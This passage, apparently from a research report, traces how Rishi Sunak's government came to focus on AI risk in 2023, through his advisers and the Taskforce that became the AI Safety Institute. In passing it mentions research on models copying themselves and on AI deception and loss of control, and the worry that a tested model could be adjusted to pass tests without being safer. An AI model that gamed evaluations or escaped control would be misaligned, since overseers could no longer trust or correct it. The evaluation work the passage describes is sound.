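On the evening of 2 November, after the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Musk before an audience of business leaders at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Critics saw the interview as the clearest sign that the whole effort was about Sunak. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill (2023) called the prime minister "oddly deferential". Sunak sought Musk's approval for the decision to invite China and did not challenge his predictions about the end of work.

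The transcript that Skeptic published supports this. When Musk forecast that eventually "no job is needed" and everyone would have a "universal high income", Sunak replied that this was a nice phrase. But he also explained why he wanted to test models before their release. He said that his job in government was to notice "a potential risk", though not a definite one, and that the state could protect the country only if it developed the ability to look for such risks. He had made the same argument more precisely at the Royal Society a week earlier. He also admitted that when he talked to people about AI, they mostly asked about their jobs, and he said the benefit that excited him most was a personal tutor for every child.

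The interview with Musk is good evidence that Sunak enjoyed the company of famous technologists and wanted their approval. That gives little reason to doubt that he believed what he said about AI risk, because people often defer to those they agree with. Musk had been warning about AI for about a decade, so he would have been a natural guest whether Sunak had sincerely come to worry about the risk or was seeking attention.

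Gill thought the effort behind the summit suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy", and perhaps thinking about his future too. Some commentators were already imagining him in a Silicon Valley job, like the one taken by Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister. The legacy motive is very plausible. Sunak was behind in the polls and had little time, and Gill expected voters to take hardly any notice of the summit, which makes it an odd choice for someone thinking mainly of the next election. But a prime minister who hopes to be remembered will usually pick a subject that he believes history will care about, so in practice this motive is hard to tell apart from conviction.

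### Jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic

The speculation about his future turned out to be partly right. Sunak left office in July 2024, and ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists the posts on which he sought advice afterwards. They include a fellowship at the Hoover Institution, an advisory role at the bank Goldman Sachs and, in autumn 2025, paid part-time senior adviser roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. He went to work for Anthropic, one of the three companies that had come to Downing Street in May 2023, and for Microsoft, the largest investor in another, OpenAI.

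ACOBA concluded that no one could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward for what Sunak had done as prime minister. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to the company. Sunak said that Anthropic had contacted him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that his payments would go to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic for two years after leaving office, and restricted him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. It reached a similar view on his Microsoft role.

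These findings make a corrupt bargain in 2023 very unlikely, although ACOBA relied on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it. ACOBA also acknowledged that some of his policies could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic. The findings do not rule out the possibility that Sunak, without being promised anything, took care to stay on good terms with the technology industry because he thought he might work in it one day. That could explain gentle treatment of the companies, but it does much less to explain why he repeated in public that their products might help terrorists or escape human control, when he could have pleased them simply by praising AI.

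### What he said later

By the end of 2025, some observers thought Sunak had changed his mind about AI risk. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) describes his view of it as having softened considerably. At a Bloomberg conference that November, he told Olson, "The right thing to do here is not to regulate", and added that companies such as OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models.

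Sunak had also opposed hasty legislation in 2023, so his position changed less than it seems, but his reason for it had weakened. In 2023 he asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand, which implied that laws might come once they did. Two years of government testing should have weakened that excuse, but he instead cited the companies' voluntary cooperation as grounds for not regulating at all. By then Microsoft and Anthropic were paying for his advice, although the money went to charity, so his remarks from this period are weak evidence of what he thought before he had any connection with them.

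He has been more consistent on testing. In the 2026 article in The Star he said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", almost the same words he had used at the Royal Society. The institute is his best-known achievement, so he has a strong reason to keep defending it.

In the interview *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak argued more strongly for giving AI attention than he ever had as prime minister. He said a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and that AI should be one of three. He wished he had done more on it himself and had spoken to the country more about the coming change. This is convincing evidence that his interest lasted. Elliott also found him building a software tool to summarise podcasts about AI while he recovered from a skiing accident.

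But the change he had in mind was mostly economic. He talked about white-collar workers who might lose their jobs faster than new ones appeared, about public distrust that could lead Western countries to regulate or ban AI, and about the danger of falling behind. He said the "biggest risk" was to ignore the technology. The interview was about jobs, so it doesn't show that he has stopped worrying about catastrophe. His regret at not having done more is some evidence of the enthusiasm for technology he brought into office, but not that the risk of extinction motivated him in 2023.

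## The advisers who brought the issue into Downing Street

Only a handful of people in and around No 10 worked on AI risk in the spring and summer of 2023, and some of them had worked together before. The dates do not fit well with the idea that they talked Sunak into it. He had already discussed existential threats with three chief executives before his dedicated AI adviser arrived, and the investor who helped design the Taskforce seems to have come in to help with growth.

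### How an issue reaches a prime minister

Nearly everyone who works for a British minister is a permanent civil servant, and the prime minister personally chooses very few advisers. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who became Boris Johnson's science and technology adviser in April 2020, explained the system in Statecraft's interview *How to Build the British ARPA*. A prime minister has about seven or eight special advisers on policy, each covering a field as large as health or defence. Phillips thought he was the first to cover science and technology. These advisers see the same papers as ministers, and a prime minister can hire them quickly and dismiss them without notice. One adviser who cares about a subject can therefore bring it attention in No 10 that it would otherwise lack.

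Phillips also described how he got the government to act on one idea. In April 2020 he and others became convinced that fast, less sensitive Covid tests would help if the government used enough of them. They spent about three months writing notes to officials, without success. Then Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, asked Phillips to write down the argument and what would refute it. Phillips wrote 20 pages on a Sunday afternoon and had several experts review them. Cummings called a meeting with the chief scientific adviser and other senior figures, and nearly all of them agreed with the paper. The prime minister's private secretary for health arranged a letter to Johnson, and Phillips helped to brief him in person. The rest of government received instructions only after that.

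The argument for these tests had hardly changed since April. The difference was that an adviser the prime minister listened to had put the right people in the same meeting. Phillips's account deserves some caution because he presents himself as right and officials as slow, but he admits that the existing testing bureaucracy took over the work in the end and, in his opinion, handled it badly. He concluded that a government that wants to do something unusual should hire a separate team for it.

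AI policy in 2023 suited this way of working. Sunak could set up a taskforce, summon company heads and announce a summit without passing a law, so he had few people to win over. One of them was presumably Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff from October 2022 to July 2024. *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, the Bennett School's biography, describes his work as getting ministers and departments behind "a limited number of outcomes". AI could hardly have become one of those outcomes against his wishes, but there is no public account of what he advised.

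### Matt Clifford

Clifford had spent most of his career helping people start companies. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which recruits promising people before they have a business and helps them build one. According to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, he stepped down as its chief executive in 2023 after 12 years but stayed on as chair. In 2022 the government chose him as the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an £800 million funder of high-risk research modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA.

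A 2024 profile in TIME credits Clifford with helping to design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023 and says he is on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. It describes the Taskforce as a body meant to lead safety research, which became its main purpose only later. Sifted, a news site about start-ups, reported soon after Clifford's appointment that he was advising on a taskforce to discuss foundation models and how they could support the British economy. The profile also says the "institute" struck deals with AI developers in June 2023, five months before AISI existed. It seems to attribute the institute's later purpose to the original Taskforce, so it is good evidence that Clifford was involved that spring, but not of what he was trying to achieve.

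Clifford credits Sunak. He told the podcast ChinaTalk in March 2024 that much of what happened in 2023 resulted from the prime minister's belief that there was limited time to act, and that Britain was "small and nimble enough" to do what other AI powers could not. Clifford's account deserves some weight because he could have claimed more credit for himself. But Sunak was still in office, and people with government posts seldom say publicly that they changed the prime minister's mind. The belief Clifford describes also concerns Britain's opportunity at least as much as the danger, so it fits the post-Brexit explanation nearly as well as the one based on Sunak's personal conviction.

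From August, Clifford was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, a job that took him about ten weeks. He told ChinaTalk that he had known AI and the companies that build it reasonably well, but had underestimated how much else was going on between those companies and the government. Some large technology firms, for example, were unhappy about the online safety bill then going through Parliament. When the interviewer suggested that he had enjoyed new organisations, funding and protection from the top, he agreed that he was "playing on easy mode". That seems right, since advisers without a prime minister's backing had been writing about AI risk since at least 2021, with little effect.

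### Henry de Zoete

Henry de Zoete knew Whitehall much better. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, and later digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. He worked closely with Cummings in both jobs (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he then co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals, sold it in 2019 and invested in more than a hundred start-ups. He was also a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board from 2020.

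De Zoete became Sunak's adviser on AI in June 2023. Trendall reports that this was a civil service position, so he was not a political appointee this time.

De Zoete's biographies give him much of the credit for what followed. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of AISI. He may well have led the work from June onwards, but he cannot have started it in that post, because the Taskforce's funding and the meeting with the chief executives both came before he took it up. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, so even if de Zoete started on 1 June, he had less than a week to come up with the idea. He could have raised the subject earlier as a member of the Cabinet Office board, but there is no sign that he did.

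He more likely helped turn promises into arrangements. On 12 June Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. TIME describes a small team in Downing Street still trying to work out what this meant, because nobody had agreed the technical details. It doesn't name the team's members, but the prime minister's new AI adviser is an obvious candidate.

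### Nitarshan Rajkumar and the officials

Expertise also came from inside the civil service. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser, spent two years in DSIT and its predecessor department, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, so Rajkumar must have joined the government before the White Paper came out.

When he left, some time after Sunak lost office, he wrote that he had spent those years creating AISI, the summit and the AI Research Resource, a public supply of computing power for researchers. Clifford replied that few people deserved more credit for the state's new capacity in AI. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then AISI, called him a technical expert who had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. Farewell messages are usually generous, but this praise is some evidence of his role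 because both men could have claimed the same achievements.

Rajkumar was well placed to explain frontier AI to ministers early on, but he was already in the department when the government called specific rules for foundation models premature. His presence was evidently not enough to change policy before the prime minister took an interest, though it probably helped the government move fast afterwards.

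Emran Mian was far more senior, as DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that he gave evidence beside Clifford, Sunak's personal representative, on 8 November, six days after the summit closed. It is hard to say more about Mian's contribution, because career officials like him rarely give interviews about their advice or are profiled in magazines. For the same reason, the public record probably exaggerates what the outsiders did.

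### James Phillips and the proposal for Sentinel

Phillips had worried about AI since his time in Johnson's No 10. He recalled in The Spectator that company researchers at the time believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. After leaving government he publicly criticised the state's handling of AI. In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to a report on AI of which Phillips was a lead author.

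Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, argued that the government had been listening to the wrong people. They said its advisory bodies had missed the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is based, and its use in large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They wanted dedicated advisers to be regularly "in the room" with the prime minister, a joint team from No 10 and DSIT that would start with AI, and much more input from the leading technology companies, which had most of the expertise. They also complained that the government's latest AI strategy made "little to no mention" of AGI or language models. This is rather unfair on AGI, because the 2021 strategy has a passage about it, which Phillips's No 10 colleague Logan Graham claims to have written.

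Their most ambitious proposal was a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. Its researchers would develop ways to examine and control the most capable AI systems while also working on regulation. The reasoning was that nobody yet knew how to write good rules for these systems, so a regulator would need to do research to find out. Sentinel would keep Britain's understanding close to the frontier without advancing it. It might judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years, and help to coordinate a slowdown. It would also fund kinds of AI that are easier to interpret, which companies might neglect in favour of more profitable models.

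AISI shares this proposal's central idea, a public body with technical staff who test the most capable models. But the two differ considerably, judging by TIME's description of the institute in January 2025.

| | Sentinel, as proposed in June 2023 | AISI, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing, methods of control, and research into more interpretable AI | Mainly testing models for dangerous abilities |
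| Access | Companies supply code and other details, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law | Voluntary access, without the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Money | Enough to work at the frontier, with DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference | £100 million in public funding |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a frontier laboratory | A technology investor, Hogarth, as chair |
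| Authority | The "brain" of a British and later an international regulator | No legal power to compel companies |
| Other countries | Partners in a shared research effort | Separate institutes that cooperate |

Macon-Cooney and colleagues called their requirements on money, freedom and leadership "red lines", and predicted that Sentinel would probably fail if the government crossed them. They thought it would be better to have no laboratory than one with too little money to matter globally. By that standard, AISI was unlikely to succeed. Yet it recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had tested 16 models when TIME reported on it, so Macon-Cooney and colleagues seem to have overestimated how much money a useful testing body needed. They may have been right about the money needed for the rest of the work they wanted Sentinel to do. TIME reported that AISI lacked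 the infrastructure, expertise and access to examine models' weights for dangers, and had not yet shown that its tests made AI safer.

The report proposing Sentinel came out on 13 June, too late to have caused most of what happened. By then Sunak had funded the Taskforce and announced the summit, and the day before he had announced the companies' promise of access. The report welcomed the Taskforce and recommended giving it more money and an initial period to look for opportunities before it settled on a mission. It proposed Sentinel as a separate body, whereas the government let the Taskforce grow into the testing role.

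The report could still have influenced that change, or the decision to make the testing body permanent in November. Its arguments may also have reached No 10 before publication. Phillips had some contact with Sunak's team. He told Statecraft that "someone very senior in the Sunak administration" had once given him advice about working as a special adviser, but he did not say when. None of this shows that anyone in government used the Sentinel proposal as a plan.

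Phillips does not seem to have thought that the government had adopted the proposal for an international laboratory, since he was still putting it forward in his article in the Spectator issue dated 28 October. He also suggested caps on the computing power used for training and "kill switches" for advanced models. He was unimpressed by the companies' testing because they assessed models only after building them and chose their own partners.

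The government also ignored the plan's least diplomatic proposal, to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and spend the money on Sentinel. Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, rejected the criticism in Times Higher Education, saying the institute was "uniquely placed" to give informed technical advice. Existing institutions could expect to lose money and standing if ministers sided with Phillips, which may be one reason Sunak found it easier to build on the Taskforce than to replace an existing institution.

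### Who knew whom

Cummings is the most obvious link between these people. He worked with de Zoete in two jobs and brought Phillips into No 10. He also made a British version of ARPA (now DARPA) one of his conditions for joining Johnson's government in 2019. Phillips helped set up the British agency, ARIA, and Clifford became its chair. Phillips said that Clifford and ARIA's chief executive still sometimes asked for his opinion.

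These ties are well documented, but they do not show that Cummings or Gove had any part in Sunak's decisions on AI. Cummings had left No 10 in 2020, and nobody seems to have said publicly who recommended de Zoete to Sunak. The group demonstrably shared the view that the state had too few technical experts and should bring in talented outsiders and free them from normal procedures. That view helps to explain why the government chose a taskforce with an outside chair, although it could have taken the same model from the Vaccine Taskforce. The view does not explain the government's concern with extreme risk. Phillips was concerned about extreme risk early, but it is not clear that Clifford or de Zoete was before 2023.

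Clifford's links with technology companies raise a different problem. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1*, a 2023 briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, lists Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's co-founders, as investors in Entrepreneur First in 2017 and 2022. So when Clifford advised the government in 2023, he chaired a firm in which Hassabis had invested, and Hassabis ran one of the three companies whose models the government wanted to test. This was a conflict of interest, and it would have helped Hassabis get a hearing. But it does not show that Clifford changed his advice as a result, and Hassabis hardly needed an intermediary.

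Some other connections are weak evidence of influence. The Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator backed de Zoete's business, and Sam Altman ran Y Combinator until 2019, but that does not mean the two men knew each other. Sunak and Phillips both complained in the last week of October 2023 about AI companies marking their own homework, but the phrase is so common in British politics that neither needed to get it from the other. Booth-Smith is now head of external affairs at Anthropic, which Graham joined in 2022, but Booth-Smith's later job is not evidence of what he told Sunak in 2023.

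### Whether they changed Sunak's mind

De Zoete's appointment was almost certainly a result of Sunak's interest in AI, as was Clifford's summit role, which began in August. Hogarth's appointment in June probably was too. All three seem to have been brought in to negotiate with companies and run the work after Sunak had decided to act on AI.

Clifford is the adviser most likely to have influenced the decision itself. He was working on the Taskforce in the spring when risk first appeared in Sunak's diary, and he knew the people issuing the warnings. He could easily have come in to work on growth and passed on their concerns. But this is an inference from his position. A note from Clifford to Sunak about catastrophic risk, dated before the DeepMind meeting of 24 April, would make it much stronger, but none seems to be public. Rajkumar could have warned ministers even earlier, but there is no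 evidence that his advice reached the prime minister at that stage.

Sunak may also have heard the case from Hassabis directly. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, but does not give the month. If this was the meeting of 24 April, the first recorded conversation about risk in Sunak's diary was with the head of an AI company, and the advisers were less important in bringing him the issue than their later reputations suggest. An adviser may have suggested the question, but Sunak could also have thought of it himself, since the pause letter had been in the news for a month by then.

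## How a fund for British AI became a safety testing body under Ian Hogarth

When Sunak funded the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, its plan was mostly about national capability and growth. It had Matt Clifford as a temporary adviser but no chair. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

### The changing purpose

In April the UK government planned to spend the Taskforce's £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. It expected to launch the first public service pilots within six months and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

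Safety was in the plan from the start. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems "the greatest capability we can develop" and promised that the Taskforce would prioritise it. But her reason was that people and businesses would then trust the technology enough to use it, and she did not mention weapons or loss of control.

Ministers and the Taskforce described its purpose differently in each of the next three major announcements.

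| Date (2023) | Main purpose | What remained of the growth agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" | Nearly everything, including the public service pilots |
| 18 June | "cutting-edge safety research" before the summit | British capabilities in foundation models, partly to tackle safety problems |
| 7 September | A research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" | New public-sector uses and British capabilities, as secondary aims |
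| 2 November | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI | Wider adoption as a result of better safety |

The biggest change came in June, when the government announced Hogarth's appointment and no longer mentioned pilots, procurement or "sovereign" capabilities, although Chloe Smith still talked about growth. Safety research therefore became a higher priority than national capability at some point in the eight weeks after 24 April. In those weeks Sunak also met the three chief executives and announced the summit.

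Some planning went into the original purpose. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had sat on the AI Council, had chaired a group for DSIT that suggested projects to the Taskforce. He told the House of Lords that some of the ideas involved working closely with teams such as government call centres (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). None of the group's ideas concerned defence. Lawrence did not say when the group met, but the Taskforce's later focus on national security evidently came from elsewhere.

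On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that might threaten public safety and global security (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In the same statement she described the April money as a way to help Britain "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

Ministers never formally dropped the older aims. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, still listed public-sector uses and British capabilities that month. Hogarth told the Lords that the Taskforce faced a "sequencing challenge" and would address the dangers first and the opportunities later. But the Taskforce's report of 30 October, published just after the six-month deadline for the pilots, did not mention them. Other parts of government may have run pilots, but these were clearly no longer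 the Taskforce's purpose.

### Ian Hogarth's writings

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where he built a system in 2005 that could label images of breast cancer biopsies. He co-founded Songkick, a music technology company, and from 2014 invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. He also co-founded the venture capital fund Plural and wrote the annual State of AI report with another investor, Nathan Benaich.

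Hogarth's first well-known essay on AI policy, *AI Nationalism* (2018), was mostly about national power. He predicted that progress in machine learning would draw governments into an arms race. He listed nine ways a state could pursue its interests, from paying for research to blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies, and expected governments to use the drastic ones more. Google's purchase of DeepMind was his main example of a deal politicians might come to regret. He thought this nationalism was dangerous, partly because a race could bring AGI sooner, and hoped countries would eventually treat AI as a global public good.

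Hogarth's earlier essay would have made him a natural chair for a fund devoted to sovereign capabilities, but by April 2023 he was better known for the argument in his Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. It came out at least ten days before Sunak funded the Taskforce, since Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) recommended it on 14 April.

Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He wrote that such a machine might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He acknowledged that nobody had built one, and that estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from a decade to half a century or more. But the leading companies were openly trying to build AGI, and the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years.

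Research on making these systems safe had not kept up. Hogarth and Benaich had found in 2021 that fewer than 100 people at the main AGI companies worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Alignment researchers made up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

Hogarth believed the companies' leaders understood the danger but carried on because they expected success to be hugely good for humanity, thought AGI would be safest in their own hands, and wanted a place in history. Many had admitted to him privately that they had no way to slow down together, so he concluded that governments had to step in and that the leaders would welcome it.

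In his *FT* essay, Hogarth described a thought experiment called "The Island", in which governments would allow work on God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, and nobody could sell the results until the system was provably safe. He also supported turning the AI companies into an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and urged governments to question AI leaders under oath. He promised to stop investing in companies that added to the race, and disclosed that he owned a small stake in one of them, Anthropic. He predicted that it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments pay attention. The British government hired him about two months later.

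### What his appointment signalled

Ministers almost certainly knew Hogarth's views, since he had published them in a national newspaper and was still promoting them three weeks before he took the post. Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (2023), an interview from 21 May, introduced him as gravely concerned about a danger that political elites had so far ignored.

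The government's announcement emphasised Hogarth's "strong commercial experience" and left out the essay and his signature on the pause letter, though Tech Monitor noted that he had criticised the speed of AI development. If Sunak had mainly wanted someone to buy AI for hospitals and schools, he could easily have found a less controversial investor.

However, Sunak did not adopt the Island, the CERN-like organisation or hearings under oath. The appointment is good evidence that Sunak wanted a chair who took extreme risk seriously, but not that he accepted Hogarth's remedies. Hogarth also had qualifications that any version of the Taskforce would have needed. He knew many leading researchers personally, and technology companies could not easily dismiss someone who had made his living from start-ups.

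Nobody involved appears to have said publicly who proposed Hogarth as chair. He told the Lords that he "was asked", without saying by whom. Clifford is an obvious candidate, because he was advising on the Taskforce while ministers looked for a chair and had known Hogarth's work for years. Hogarth thanked him for feedback on *AI Nationalism* in 2018, and that week Clifford called the essay "a must read" in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. But after the Financial Times essay, anyone in Downing Street could have thought of Hogarth.

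### The terms of the post

Hogarth worked unpaid, alongside his job at Plural, and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government promised him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. But his Taskforce was legally part of DSIT. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that DSIT's permanent secretary was responsible for its spending and that the usual Treasury controls applied. Hogarth's ability to act quickly depended largely on Sunak's support.

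His investments were a more awkward problem. DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, identifies four companies that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which DSIT did not consider within scope but which became a Taskforce partner that autumn. The agreement fixed the sale prices at June 2023 levels so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair. He also had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest.

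These arrangements took months and were not very transparent. Munby (2023), DSIT's permanent secretary, told the Lords committee on 19 October that the signed agreement was commercially sensitive and that she would not publish it. She also wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" measures for each holding, which suggests they had not finished. By then the Taskforce had spent four months seeking access to models from companies including Anthropic. DSIT later published the names of the companies and the main terms.

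Selling his Anthropic shares turned out to be very costly for Hogarth. The Star reported in 2026 that the company could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. He could not have foreseen that, but he knew he was giving up a stake in one of the best-funded AI start-ups for an unpaid job, and he told the Lords that there was "some definite lunacy" in it. The sale is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he had written, and it makes it unlikely that he took the post to enrich himself through Anthropic, although it did not end his friendships in the industry.

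### The negotiations over access to models

In May, the three companies promised Sunak early access to their models. He announced the promise on 12 June, but the two sides had not yet agreed what early access meant in practice. TIME gives the fullest account of the negotiations that followed.

The government first asked for the models' weights. Anyone with these numbers can run the models on their own computers, alter them and study their inner workings. With the weights, officials could have tested the models on secure government machines, using classified information about nuclear or biological weapons.

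The companies refused to hand over the weights, which were their most valuable intellectual property and which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from theft. They also worried that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand them too, including undemocratic ones. The government withdrew the request once it realised it could do the tests it wanted through a chat interface. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake, and concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important.

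The tests would now run on the companies' computers, where employees might watch, learn which questions the government asked and adjust a model to pass without making it safer. In the eventual compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of the models and asked about harmless substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that a model which can give detailed advice on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

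TIME does not date the compromise, but the Taskforce's reports show that access took far longer than Sunak's announcement had implied. In September, Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed" to "deep model access". On 30 October, more than four months after Sunak announced the deal and two days before the summit, the Taskforce was still working with them "to secure" it. AISI later tested at least three models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

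The government's request for model weights suggests that British policy was not only about attracting investment, because a government with that sole aim would be unlikely to begin by demanding the companies' most valuable property. The request also doesn't fit well with the idea that the companies were dictating policy. But the government had no legal power to insist, so the companies decided how much it could see.

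### Staff, partners and the advisory board

When Hogarth arrived at DSIT, he found one frontier AI researcher there, Nitarshan Rajkumar. The Taskforce's first report dates Rajkumar's arrival to April 2023, after the White Paper came out. This conflicts with UKTN's later statement that he spent two years in DSIT and its predecessor. The Taskforce's date is probably more reliable, since Hogarth published it while the two men were working together. If it is right, Rajkumar could not have changed the White Paper from inside DSIT.

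Recruitment was slow because private employers offered some researchers ten times as much money. By 12 September, Hogarth had ten people with frontier expertise. He preferred to measure progress by the team's combined experience, which he put at three years in June, 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. This measure makes the team's growth look more impressive, because hiring one professor can add 20 years. A simpler measure is the number of technical researchers, which was 23 in February 2024 according to *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report (Hogarth, 2024).

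Yarin Gal, a professor at Oxford, became research director, and David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, helped to plan the work. Other early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who had run his private office for domestic policy, to manage the civil servants. Sunak probably would not have given up such a senior aide for a project he considered a publicity exercise.

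The Taskforce also relied on outside partners, and had 11 by the end of October. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find out whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Apollo Research studied deception by AI systems and helped the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of them. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on cyber attacks. Much of the expertise in testing for extreme risks therefore came from the AI safety community, and few people outside that community and the AI companies had such expertise.

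The first seven members of the advisory board, whom the Taskforce announced in September, were an unusual group:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who had signed the pause letter.
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security.
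- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
- Matt Clifford, as vice chair.

None of them worked for a frontier AI company. The three security officials also framed the Taskforce's concerns in terms Whitehall recognised. Hogarth told the Lords that an AI system very good at writing software could help criminals attack computer networks, and one very good at biology could make a biological attack easier. Britain already had experts on both kinds of attack, but they had not been working with people who understood frontier models.

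Members of the Lords committee questioned gaps in the Taskforce's membership. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, pointed out that the board included no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Hogarth seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. He replied that he was only 11 weeks into the job and would add more members, but that the security risks were urgent. The Taskforce was doing some work on social harms. It already had a partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, working on social evaluations, and in October it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter.

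Lawrence, who had advised the government for seven years, was annoyed to hear that it lacked expertise, and he wondered why a project about security was not in the Ministry of Defence. He also thought the Taskforce was getting too much attention for its size. Its £100 million was spread over five years, he told the committee, while the state's main research funder spent about £7 billion a year. By that comparison, extreme risk had become a much higher priority for the prime minister's time than for public spending.

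### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak announced on 26 October that he would create the AI Safety Institute, and the government launched it on 2 November, at the end of the summit. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, presented it as the Taskforce on a "permanent footing", with the same chair and advisory board. The institute's remit ran from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" that humanity might lose control of AI completely. Its first job was to prepare tests for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024.

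In a letter to the Lords, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) repeated Sunak's arguments that only governments could properly test for threats to national security and that ministers needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it well. She added that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that AISI was "not a regulator" and would not decide the government's rules.

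The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all welcomed the institute, as did senior executives at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Their support was not surprising, because AISI could not stop them from releasing a model, and customers might trust a product more if a government had examined it. Donelan argued similarly at the end of her letter that better safety would lead to "increased adoption" of advanced AI in Britain. She had used the same reasoning in April, and now used it to justify a body that no longer bought AI for public services.

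### Whether Hogarth caused the change

The order of events suggests that Sunak changed the Taskforce's direction and then found a chair who suited it. He announced the summit on 7 June and the promise of access to models on 12 June. DSIT's register gives both 12 and 14 June as the start of Hogarth's appointment, so he started no earlier than the day of the second announcement. The press release of 18 June already described safety research as his main task for the coming months.

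Hogarth's own account supports this. He told the Lords that he had been told to report to Sunak and the technology secretary, and to quickly build a research team that could work out the right "guardrails" for AI. In his progress reports he called this a mission "given to us by the Prime Minister". As a serving chair, Hogarth had good reason to credit the prime minister, but he would also have gained from presenting the change as his own idea.

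Hogarth could still have influenced the Taskforce's new purpose before his appointment. Ministers must have talked to him before June, and he might have accepted only on condition that the Taskforce concentrated on safety. Sunak or his advisers may also have read Hogarth's Financial Times essay. The essay had little immediate effect, since the government put national capability first when it funded the Taskforce at least ten days later. But officials had probably drafted most of that announcement already. A draft of the Taskforce's remit from May would help show whether the new purpose came before or after the first conversations with Hogarth, but none seems to be public.

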